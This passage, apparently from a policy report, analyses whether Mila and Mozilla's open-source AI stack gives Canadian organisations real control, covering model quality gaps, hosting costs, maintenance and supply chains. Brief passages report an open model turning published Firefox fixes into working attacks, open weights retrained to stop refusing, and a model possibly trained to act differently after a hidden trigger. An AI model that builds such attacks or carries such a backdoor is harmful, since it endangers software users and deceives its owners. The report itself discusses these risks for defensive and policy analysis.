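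The gap depends on the subject too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months across its general index since January 2026. In cybersecurity it found six to seven months, as Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best open-weight model there, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's models from March and April, while the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

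Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident. Nobody has tuned a model towards the manufacturer's repair logs, so the eight-to-ten-month gap may be the more relevant estimate for the technician.

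### Whether last year's quality is enough for an office

The manufacturer can't run the best open models anyway, because they are too big for its server room. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an older Kimi model needs sixteen data-centre chips costing US$240,000. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 below. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models on consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less. A small firm that buys one good graphics card should therefore expect a model roughly as good as last year's best.

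A less capable model is good enough for many office tasks. When the technician asks about the bolts, the search program finds two passages, and the model only has to identify the newer one. Once a model does this reliably, a more capable one adds nothing. The same is true of tidying up an email or summarising a two-page procedure. Developers in Mozilla's survey also complained less often about the performance of open models, which 17% said wasn't good enough, than about infrastructure costs (27%) or maintenance (24%).

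Longer professional work is a different matter. Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test in which graders compare pieces of professional work. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and on its usual scale a lead of 92 points means that the stronger side wins

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%

of comparisons. The open model would still win more than a third of them, and Kimi K3 is far larger than anything the manufacturer could run. The difference is starker with very long texts. Asked to find several facts scattered through a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. That would hurt someone who pastes in a whole project archive, but hardly matters if the search program sends 15,000 tokens at a time.

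Epoch's staff also gave six leading models eleven tasks from their own jobs, such as making graphics and drafting short research reports. No model met their standards reliably. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with those. This was one small test at a demanding employer, but Mozilla's claim should be most likely to hold for well-defined tasks. Its example of the small manufacturer includes a software team that uses the assistant to write code.

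The claim seems likely to hold for finding, summarising and drafting, but it is doubtful for long tasks that an agent does alone. Even if an open model handles nine requests in ten, the tenth may be the one that matters most, such as the tender document that pays for the new press. The manufacturer can check this with the trial on past questions that it would run before any change of model, provided the staff who judge the answers don't know which model wrote them.

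### How much use makes owning cheaper

Suppose a company processes V million tokens a month. A provider that charges p dollars per million tokens sends a bill for pV. If the company runs its own model, it pays a fixed amount F each month for hardware and staff, however little it uses them, plus a running cost of c for every million tokens, mostly electricity. The two options cost the same when

pV = F + cV, or V = F / (p − c).

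Owning is cheaper above that volume. If the provider charges less than the company's own running cost, owning never pays.

Suppose the manufacturer has 40 employees who each ask 20 questions a day, 20 days a month, for a monthly total of 16,000 questions. As in the earlier example, each question requires 18,000 input tokens of instructions, passages and notes, and the answer is 500 output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs US$15 per million output tokens, according to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), which puts input prices at about a fifth of output prices, or US$3 here. Each question costs 5.4 cents for input and 0.75 cents for output. Over the month, the company processes 296 million tokens and pays US$984, so p, the average price per million tokens, is about US$3.32.

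To run its own model, it might buy a computer with one strong graphics card for US$6,000 and use it for three years, which comes to US$167 a month. Ten hours of work a month at US$75 an hour, roughly the engineer's salary assumed earlier, adds US$750, so F is US$917. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts c at three cents per million tokens when each question comes with 8,000 tokens of documents and 14 cents with 32,000, so ten cents is a fair guess for 18,000.

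V = 917 / (3.32 − 0.10) ≈ 285 million tokens a month

The manufacturer is just above break-even and saves less than US$40 a month.

A hospital with 5,000 staff, each working 20 shifts a month, needs a much bigger machine. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the total cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at US$1.013 million over five years, or about US$16,900 a month. This includes power, cooling and maintenance, so c is close to zero. With two engineers at US$12,500 a month each, F is about US$41,900, and V is 12.6 billion tokens, or about seven questions per person per shift. That is lower than the manufacturer's 19 a day because the hospital spreads the cost of its engineers over many more people.

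| Assumption | Small firm, tokens a month | Questions per employee per day | Hospital, tokens a month | Questions per employee per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 285 million | 19 | 12.6 billion | 7 |
| Half the staff time | 168 million | 11 | 8.9 billion | 5 |
| Twice the staff time | 518 million | 35 | 20.1 billion | 11 |
| Hardware costs 50% more | 311 million | 21 | 15.2 billion | 8 |
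| Provider charges US$0.60 per million | 1.8 billion | 124 | 69.8 billion | 38 |

Staff time makes up more than four fifths of the small manufacturer's fixed cost. If the partners' foundation layer halved that time, the manufacturer would save more than it would by getting its computer for free. The hospital might instead need more staff, since someone has to be on call at night. Adding a second server in case the first fails would raise the hospital's break-even point to about ten questions per shift.

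Memory chips became more expensive in 2026, and AI hardware contains a lot of memory. The table uses a 50% increase in hardware cost, though the actual increase for a given machine may be higher or lower. Break-even rises by 9% for the small firm and 20% for the hospital, where hardware is a larger part of the total. Providers have to buy memory too, so p could also rise and cancel part of the effect.

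### Idle machines and falling prices

An owned machine costs the same even when nobody uses it. Its cost per million tokens is F/V + c, so if the manufacturer's staff ask only five questions a day, they use 74 million tokens at about US$12.50 per million, nearly four times the provider's price. Even a busy office leaves its machine idle at night and at weekends, because it is open for about 160 of the 730 hours in a month.

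In an optimistic estimate, Pan and colleagues calculate that a US$2,000 graphics card running a small open model pays for itself in two and a half months, compared with using OpenAI's GPT-5. But they assume that the card runs at full capacity throughout working hours, producing 114 million tokens a month, and they don't count staff costs. They describe small companies as using fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At 10 million, GPT-5 would cost about US$71 a month at the prices they use, so the card would take over two years to pay for itself. One hour of an engineer's time each month would cancel the saving.

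The opposite mistake is to calculate V without checking whether a machine can process that many tokens. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) prices a rented server with one Nvidia A100 chip at about US$2,241 a month. If a provider charges US$0.60 per million tokens, the server has to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even, but in the paper's measurements it managed about 288 million. Other benchmarks have small models processing 4,000 to 5,000 tokens a second on the same chip, which would be well over 10 billion a month, but only with 64 requests in progress at once, and forty people at a press factory will rarely send that many.

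The last row of the table is the most awkward for the partners. Sonnet 4.6 may be much better than a model that runs on one graphics card. If so, a fair comparison would use a cheaper closed model, or the same open model rented from a hosting company. At US$0.60 per million tokens, the manufacturer would pay US$178 a month, so it couldn't save much by buying a computer.

Renting an open model is therefore a third option. According to Mozilla's report, the best open model is only three points below the closed leader and costs about three fifths as much. A customer gets that discount without owning any hardware, and she can move to another host that runs the same weights. But she still has to send passages from her manuals to an outside host. For a small organisation, the main reasons to own hardware are privacy and control, and cost is secondary.

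Falling prices make the purchase riskier. In Mozilla's figures, the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. If p halved while the manufacturer's costs stayed the same, its break-even would double to nearly 590 million tokens, with most of the computer's three years remaining.

Rental prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, and Anthropic launched Fable at twice the price of its previous most expensive model, according to BetaKit's *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives*. A company that always wants the newest model may pay more even as models of last year's quality get cheaper. Owners avoid sudden price increases, and a hospital on an annual budget may value that more than a lower average cost.

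The savings from discounts on closed models also depend on the work. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the price for input that they have recently processed and kept. In the manufacturer's case, only the 2,000 tokens of instructions repeat from one question to the next, so the discount would cut the bill by about 9%. Coding agents save more because they mostly resend the same text. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that caching cut Claude's price to US$0.57 per million tokens, compared with US$2.83 for a shared local machine. Despite this lower price, Claude's total bill was more than three times as high, at US$8,785 against US$2,560, because the Claude set-up processed 17 times as many tokens.

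### What companies have done

Cohere, the Toronto AI developer, published the weights of Command A+ in May 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) describes a model for office agents that runs on two Nvidia H100 chips or one newer B200. It has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion for each token, which keeps it fast. The model is a plausible choice for a hospital that wants a Canadian one, though the hardware is still too expensive for most small firms.

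On Cohere's own test of whether an agent can use information from an earlier session, Command A+ scored 54%, up from 39% for its predecessor. So a model built for this kind of work still fell well short on the ability that Mila and Mozilla's portable memory depends on.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax databases, spent US$40 million on training its own model, starting from what it called "a strong open-source foundation" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company's technology chief told Business Insider that this foundation was Alibaba's Qwen, and Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* confirms it. Hundreds of specialists helped the company train Qwen further on legal and tax material. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) reports that the resulting model, Thomson, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of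 GPT-5.5 in the company's tests.

Yet Thomson Reuters still rents. *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, in The Next Web, reports that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, still relies mostly on Claude. CoCounsel's first use of the company's own model, Thomson, is to go through large numbers of documents and fill in a table. The technology chief compared the decision to build Thomson to buying a house instead of renting, since an owner builds up lasting value. That makes sense for a company that sells legal answers to thousands of firms. At the manufacturer's price, US$40 million would pay for 650 million questions.

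Smaller companies seem to follow the same pattern. The Toronto investor Georgian generally uses closed models itself but often recommends tuned open ones for its portfolio companies' products. Its head of AI engineering told The Logic that some of those companies cut their token costs by more than 80%, though other measures contributed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation.

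Training a small model for a single job is worthwhile when the job is repeated often. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports training an open model with 8 billion parameters to follow fixed procedures, at a one-off cost of US$50 to US$80. Its quality came close to that of the best models, at about a 65th of the price per token if the chip is kept busy. The manufacturer could use such a model to sort repair reports, for example, but would still need a more general one for other work.

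A company can mix the two by keeping confidential and routine questions on its own machine and sending the hard ones to a rented model. If the manufacturer sent a tenth of its questions to Sonnet 4.6, it would pay about US$98 a month on top of the cost of its own machine. Someone would have to decide which questions may leave the company and make sure the software sends only those.

### What the owner takes over

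A provider does a good deal of work that customers never see. An organisation with its own model has to do this work or pay somebody else for it:

- It has to install updates, and one update can force another. The smallest version of Command A+ needs a recent release of the serving program vLLM and an extra library from Cohere, according to Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*. Security fixes are more urgent, because attackers can study them too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases for about US$1,000 each. A company that installs fixes once a quarter gives attackers plenty of time.
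- It has to decide when to replace the model. A downloaded model is exactly as good in two years as it is today, which is reassuring for a tested procedure and a disadvantage for almost everything else.
- It has to notice when the server stops at two in the morning, when answers get worse, or when somebody in accounts starts asking for ways into the payroll system. A closed provider can watch for misuse across all its customers.
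- It has to produce its own evidence for auditors. Mozilla's report acknowledges that closed services come with security certification and terms for health data as standard. The hospital would have to arrange the equivalent itself.
- It has to supply safeguards, since an open-weight model arrives without the provider's filters and its trained refusals vary a lot. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous cyber and biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

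Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests and publish the altered version. This doesn't change the manufacturer's copy, but an administrator might download the altered version by mistake. He should download the files from the original developer and compare their checksums, short codes that change if anybody alters a file, with the developer's. The foundation layer could do this automatically.

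### The argument over publishing capable weights

Some people in AI safety object to releasing the weights of highly capable models at all, because a model good enough to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can't be recalled once its weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, block an account, and fix a weakness in its safeguards for everybody at once. A company that publishes the weights can do none of this for the copies on other people's machines.

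Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and scientific adviser, has long supported open science, but he warns that publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful systems also gives them to people who want to cause harm. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, says that weights cannot be recalled once released, but it also credits open weights with benefits for research and transparency.

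The evidence for this objection grew stronger in 2026. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released in February. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, for safety work. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise.

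The short delay between closed and open models also affects security. If an open model matches a closed one after six months, defenders have about six months to use the closed model to find and fix the weaknesses it can exploit. A shorter delay gives the manufacturer a comparable open model sooner, but it leaves whoever maintains its software less time to make those fixes.

Mila and Mozilla have the fairly strong reply that they plan to package models other developers have already released. Someone who wants GLM-5.3 for an attack can download it today and has no use for an office assistant with access controls. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that capable open models have already made it pointless to confine such abilities to a few trusted users. Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model and examine their own code without sending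 it to anyone. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

The reply holds better for the software than for the campaign around it. Mozilla wants governments and investors to fund open source AI, and more funding and users would encourage developers to release stronger models. The objection applies to those releases even if the foundation layer adds very little risk. Neither partner appears to have said whether it would stop packaging a model or oppose its release above some level of capability.

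The partners don't have to settle this for the technician's assistant. It needs to read a manual and compare two dates, and a model that fits on one graphics card can probably do that without being among the most capable at hacking. They could make such a model the default, with its guardrails switched on, and let organisations that need a stronger one choose it themselves.

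## Checking what sovereignty the stack delivers

No supplier can switch off a model that an organisation runs itself, which is an advantage regardless of price or quality. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to restore Fable worldwide the next day, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

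If the small manufacturer had rented Fable, it would have lost the model on a Friday night. It could have switched to an older model that stayed available, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and the technician might have had a slightly worse assistant for 19 days. If the manufacturer had run an open-weight model on its own machine, she would have noticed nothing. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, makes the same point about downloaded Chinese models like DeepSeek and Kimi.

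This is good evidence for part of what Mila and Mozilla promise. But an assistant also depends on chips, updates and future models, and "sovereign" can refer to control over any of these.

### A person's, an organisation's and a country's control

In March, Mila wrote that AI should give "people, institutions, and nations real choices". The partnership could do this for one of these groups but not the others.

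The technician controls her data if she can read, correct and delete what the assistant remembers about her, decide who sees it, and take it elsewhere. The manufacturer controls its system if it can decide where the system processes data, replace any part, and keep working when a supplier changes its terms. The Eclipse Foundation's *Sovereign AI Foundation*, a group that helps organisations assess open source AI, is concerned with much the same freedoms. Canada controls its supply if no foreign company or government can cut off the AI that Canadian hospitals and businesses rely on, or if Canada could replace that AI in time.

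The table compares four ways of running the assistant.

| Set-up | The technician's control over her data | The manufacturer's control over its system | Canada's control over its supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented closed American model | Depends on her employer's and the provider's settings | Low | Low |
| Chinese open-weight model on an American company's cloud in Montreal | Depends mostly on her employer | Medium, since it can move the model to another host | Low, since the machines answer to a foreign owner |
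| The same model on the manufacturer's own server | Depends on her employer | High | Medium, since new chips and new models come from abroad |
| Cohere's Command A+ on the manufacturer's own server | Depends on her employer | High | A little higher, since a Canadian company can train the next model |

The technician gains little from her employer's new server. It keeps her notes away from an American provider, but whoever administers it may be able to read her note about her pay dispute. If she leaves, the company could reasonably claim the notes about press number four, but the note that she prefers short answers belongs to her. A portable memory for workplaces would need to record who owns each note, and Mila and Mozilla haven't said how theirs would decide that.

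A country's control can also conflict with an organisation's. If the Canadian government banned Chinese models from hospitals, Canada would depend less on China, but a hospital that wanted the strongest open-weight model would have less choice.

### Who could withdraw each part

Canada starts from a weak position. RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that three American companies receive about 85% of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, and three account for about 88% of businesses' use of large general-purpose models. Nvidia has 80–90% of the market for advanced AI chips.

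The partners have not named most of the foundation layer's components, so parts of this audit rest on the most likely suppliers.

| Part | Who makes or runs it | Whose law matters | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Probably Nvidia, a Californian company whose chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan | US export controls | Installed chips keep working, but replacements and driver updates may stop |
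| Servers | Hypertec of Montreal, for the first Canadian deployments | Canadian | Another company can build them around the same chips |
| Model | The user's choice; Chinese companies train the leading open-weight models | Canadian law for the user, Chinese law for a Chinese developer | The downloaded copy keeps working, but there are no new versions |
| Hosting | The organisation itself or a company it hires | Canadian, and also American if the host is American | An owned server is unaffected; a customer of a host has to move |
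| Foundation layer | Mila in Montreal and Mozilla in San Francisco | Canadian and American law for the maintainers, the licence for users | Existing copies keep working, but somebody else has to fix them |
| Other open source software | Developers in many countries, often working through American companies or foundations | The licences, and the maintainers' own laws | Same as for the foundation layer |
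| Company files and memory | The organisation | Canadian privacy law | No outside supplier, provided there is a readable backup |

A rented model can stop within hours, while an owned system keeps running but gradually gets worse. Without security fixes, the system could become risky within weeks. An office model might still be useful after a year or two, and the chips could last three to five years. Owning the system therefore gives the manufacturer time to find other suppliers, which it will still need.

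Chips are the hardest part to replace. The federal government acknowledges in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that factories abroad make nearly all the graphics chips used for AI. The strategy also describes Hypertec as Nvidia's first Canadian partner to manufacture systems in the country. A server that Hypertec builds in Canada would therefore probably contain a chip designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Software that also ran on AMD's chips would reduce the dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States, because AMD is American too. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export controls on Nvidia's chips caused long delays in Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer.

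Chinese models create a different kind of dependence. A file of weights by itself can't send the manufacturer's manuals to Beijing. An agent that can run code and reach the internet could leak data, whoever trained the model, so the software around it should block connections it doesn't need. Other risks are harder to remove. A developer may have trained the model to avoid certain political subjects or to behave differently after a particular trigger, and a buyer can't rule this out without the training data. Slanted answers about Taiwan would matter in a school or a foreign ministry, but not to a manufacturer using the model for questions about the bolts on a cutting press.

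The Chinese government could also tell its companies to stop publishing weights. The foundation layer's interface contracts should then make it easier to switch to a model from Cohere or Mistral, though the replacement may be less capable.

Mozilla's base in San Francisco is a smaller problem than it looks. The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could badly disrupt Mozilla's work with its Canadian staff. But US export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely download, and no order could delete the copies people already have. Mila leads the technical work, so it should be able to continue without Mozilla, at least for a while. Mozilla.ai keeps its code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If the foundation layer's code is also stored there, Mila should keep a complete copy on a Canadian server, which would cost very little.

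Buyers are most likely to confuse location with control when choosing a host. Some American cloud companies let customers hold their own encryption keys and keep data inside the country. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take that promise as an admission that American law still reaches these services. A Canadian-owned host would avoid most of this exposure to American law. Mila, Hypertec and the infrastructure company 5C are setting up a centre in Montreal with computing for researchers and start-ups, according to BetaKit's *Mila partners with Hypertec and 5C to launch Sovereign AI Research Hub*. A charity without its own servers would need something similar.

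The manufacturer can test much of this in an afternoon. It should disconnect the assistant from the internet and have the technician log in and ask about the bolts. The login may well fail, because many companies verify their staff through Microsoft or Google accounts. The test may also reveal a guardrail that runs on somebody else's server or a program that checks its licence online. The manufacturer should then rebuild the system on a second machine from its own backups, without downloading anything. If both tests succeed, the assistant should keep working after the sudden loss of any one software supplier.

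### Canada's strategy and its money

One of the six main goals of "AI for All", the Canadian government's June 2026 strategy, is to build "sovereign" computing, data and talent. The government plans to build important capabilities in Canada where possible, work with allies on others, and buy the rest. It wants the infrastructure to operate under Canadian control and law, and not on platforms that a foreign government can withdraw, as the United States did with two platforms a week after the strategy's release.

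Most of the detailed commitments concern hardware:

- Canada plans to have a leading public supercomputer by 2031. The government had already opened applications to build it in April, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).
- An extra C$700 million will help smaller companies pay for computing through an existing C$300 million fund. By May that fund had supported 44 projects with C$66 million, or C$1.5 million each on average, as the Government of Canada (2026) announced.
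- The government was completing agreements for large data centres that could provide 850 megawatts by 2030 and later expand to 2,300.

The strategy cites an estimate that Canadian businesses will need 5,500 megawatts of AI computing by 2030. The planned 850 megawatts would cover about 15% of that, and the full expansion would cover only 42%. The government expects the largest cloud companies, which are mostly American, to supply much of the rest. In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Guillaume Beaumier argues that a country relying on data centres under foreign control risks paying for its own dependence.

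Besides leading the international effort on open source AI, Canada will create an inventory and shared library of tools for researchers, small businesses and non-profits. The foundation layer would be an obvious candidate for that library. The strategy includes "Canadian AI institutes" in the international effort but doesn't name Mila, which got its open source role later. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada joins the movement to make AI more open source* that Jaxson Khan, who runs the consultancy Aperture AI, wanted "more specificity around what their goals are". The government could start by saying how many organisations it wants to use the library, and by when.

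The strategy's aim of wider AI adoption may also conflict with its aim of sovereignty. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034. Only about 8% of small and medium-sized businesses use it now, and the quickest way for most of them to start is to subscribe to an American chatbot. If new users chose the same suppliers as current ones, meeting the target would leave five times as many businesses dependent on those suppliers. An easily installed foundation layer would help with both aims, which is probably the best argument for funding it publicly.

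### Cooperation among middle powers

In *Mozilla President* (2026), an opinion article for Fortune, Surman argues that countries like Canada should build open source AI together. He points to the European Union's plans to support open source throughout the AI stack and to a British fund for open source developers. Marc Etienne Ouimette, a Montreal consultant who used to lead AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told Hemmadi that governments could divide up the missing parts of the stack and build an alternative that no single country could easily afford.

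Open source suits this kind of cooperation because partners can't take back what they have already published. If Germany paid for a search component and later left the project, Canada could keep using the code. By contrast, the country that hosts a shared supercomputer can change who gets access. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Canada will also cooperate in this way by joining Europe's supercomputer programme.

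The weakness of Surman's plan is that a country can use the software without paying for it, so every government has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Contributors do get some benefits that free riders miss, since they can make sure the software works well in their own languages and they end up with engineers who understand it. These benefits may persuade a few governments to pay, but probably not all.

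Canada and Germany launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share AI models, infrastructure, research and testing standards. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership". According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026), recent joint announcements covered investment in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for safer AI, and support for Cohere's growth. Neither is a shared open source stack, though both may be worthwhile. The alliance could help Mila and Mozilla more directly by adopting their interface contracts as common standards, so that German and Canadian components were interchangeable.

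France is another possible partner. On 8 October, Mila (2026) announced closer research cooperation with Inria, the French national institute for digital science. Inria has years of experience with scikit-learn, a widely used free machine-learning library, and could teach Mila a lot about maintaining software that thousands of people depend on.

So far, the foundation layer's announced backers are Mozilla, Hypertec and the Canadian government. Mozilla says it is inviting other governments and funders to join. A contribution from even one of them would be much better evidence of a middle-power coalition than another statement of shared values.

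### Open source, a national champion or the best foreign model

Surman told Hemmadi that open source models are "capable enough" but that there is no easy way to get a whole system running. He also cites a study in which open models' share of use on one popular service rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. The increase shows that developers want open models, but it is weak evidence about middle powers, since many of the companies that switch choose Chinese models. Surman wants an alternative to both Silicon Valley and China's laboratories. The foundation layer could make such an alternative easier to use, but someone else would have to train the models.

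Supporters of national champions want Canada to do that training. The government argues that dependence on foreign models gives other countries leverage, especially in defence and sensitive public services. It plans to buy more from Canadian companies and has proposed a C$500 million fund that could take stakes in them. Cohere is the leading candidate because it builds models for businesses and governments that handle sensitive data, and it can also develop future models.

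But a national champion may not stay Canadian. According to the strategy, nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with their headquarters abroad. In *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, Potter (2026) reports that Cohere agreed in September to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval. The merger may strengthen Cohere, but Canada would have to share influence over the company. *Canada's AI Moat Is a Mirage* adds that Cohere's investors include the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Salesforce, although minority investors don't necessarily control a company. Cohere's open-weight releases partly address this problem, because customers can keep Command A+ whoever owns Cohere later.

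Others would buy the best foreign systems and regulate how companies use them. *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) cites experts who point out that France and Germany use American data centres and models under local rules. They also think the Canadian strategy's C$2.3 billion is too little to make much difference to domestic infrastructure. Buying foreign systems would give Canadian companies better models for long, difficult tasks, where open models lag most.

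Canadian privacy law, however, could not have kept Fable running during the June shutdown. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute told The Peak that the United States was willing to treat access to leading AI systems "as a geopolitical lever". But the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and left older models available. A company that uses Fable to draft marketing copy could easily tolerate the risk of such a shutdown, but a hospital that relies on it in the emergency department could not.

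The three approaches can also support one another. Khan sees open source as a third option alongside Canadian champions and negotiated access to American models. A company that uses both rented and owned models has a fallback if a supplier withdraws one. Mila works with all three kinds of supplier. Besides its partnership with Mozilla, it is working on Quebec French with Cohere, according to Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). In July, two weeks after Fable came back, it also agreed to a partnership that gives its researchers access to Anthropic's models (Mila, 2026). That seems sensible for a research institute, but it fits less well with the choice Solomon offered in September between depending on foreign technology and building more at home.

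### Criticism of the word "sovereign"

Several critics think the label implies something Canada can't have. MacMillan, in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, argues that the government's earlier computing plan used location "as a proxy for sovereignty", putting machines on Canadian soil without settling who controls the hardware or who can access the data. Lowey (2026), in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*, reports that Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto's Munk School consider full AI sovereignty unattainable because the supply chain crosses so many borders. BetaKit's opinion piece *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* objects that officials apply the label to very different projects without a consistent standard.

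One reply is to define sovereignty more narrowly. The consultancy Deloitte limits it to control and jurisdiction, so a system can qualify with foreign parts. Bruce Tong goes further in Policy Options (2026), arguing that Canada should be able to "leave, switch, audit and endure" and shouldn't try to build everything. Under either definition, the manufacturer's assistant could be reasonably sovereign with a Chinese model and an American chip. The June strategy also partly answers MacMillan, because it calls for Canadian control as well as Canadian locations. The critics are still right that a narrow definition hidden in a report won't change what most people take the word to mean.

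ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, makes a more cynical objection. It calls sovereign AI a "sales channel" through which governments spend public money on graphics chips. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about US$30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The objection is weaker against free software that can run on a machine the customer already owns. It would be stronger if public funds for the foundation layer were spent mainly on new servers from Hypertec.

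Mozilla made a larger promise in September, saying the foundation layer would ensure organisations "full control over their technology and data". The layer could plausibly give the manufacturer control over its files and let it keep using its current model without anyone's permission. But "full control" is too strong, because the layer can't guarantee access to the next model or a replacement chip.

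## Maintaining the software and getting it adopted

The manufacturer's copy of the foundation layer will need regular fixes. Mila and Mozilla have described what they will release, but they don't appear to have said who will maintain it afterwards or for how long.

### What has to happen after release

Most of the layer's code and most of its flaws will probably come from other projects. Suppose somebody discovers on 1 March that the search program sometimes ignores permissions. Its developers publish a fix on 4 March. Mila and Mozilla check that the fixed version works with the other parts and release an updated layer on 9 March. The manufacturer's IT contractor installs it on 30 March.

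The flaw was open for 29 days, only five of which were due to the partners. For 26 days, attackers could study the published fix. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that a model can build an attack from such a fix. Automatic updates would remove most of the delay, but a bad update could then stop the assistant during the working day.

The software will often need security fixes. Carey (2026) writes in *Mozilla Report* that security researchers reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, during its first eight weeks at the Linux Foundation. That is about four a week for one part of the stack.

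New models also add testing work. Three models on three kinds of hardware make nine combinations, and all nine need retesting whenever the serving software is upgraded. It makes sense for Mila to run these tests once and publish the results so that each small firm doesn't have to.

This work needs paid staff. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part*, organisations spend nearly half their development time on maintenance and production issues. At the salary assumed earlier, four maintainers would cost C$800,000 a year. If building the layer uses C$4 million of Mozilla's C$5 million, the remaining C$1 million would pay them for fifteen months.

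In the Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025*, 53% of customers surveyed expected guarantees of long-term support and 47% expected rapid security patches. A hospital that installs the layer in 2027 might reasonably want a written promise of fixes until 2032. A research institute funded by grants can't easily make that promise, but a company that sells support could.

It is less clear who would pay such a company. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models handle roughly a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, offers some hope. Mozilla reports that it has over 20 million daily users and depends largely on their donations and on code from its community. Businesses seldom donate but do buy support contracts.

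Volunteers may be less help than they used to be, because AI agents have made code easy to write but not to check. Jorge Castro of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, who uses agents to run the Linux project Bluefin, found that shipping faster brought him more work, according to *You will be busier by a lot* (Biberovic, 2026). *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) notes that a growing number of maintainers no longer accept outside changes. *Building AI the open source way* (Proffitt, 2026) lists burnout among maintainers as a finding of research by Red Hat and the Linux Foundation.

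If the layer attracted 50 contributions a week and each took half an hour to review, reviewing them would take 25 hours a week. The interface contracts should reduce this work, because an automatic test can reject a search program for leaving out the date without anyone reading its code. However, the test may not detect that a program also sends the query to a third party.

### What Mozilla's survey found

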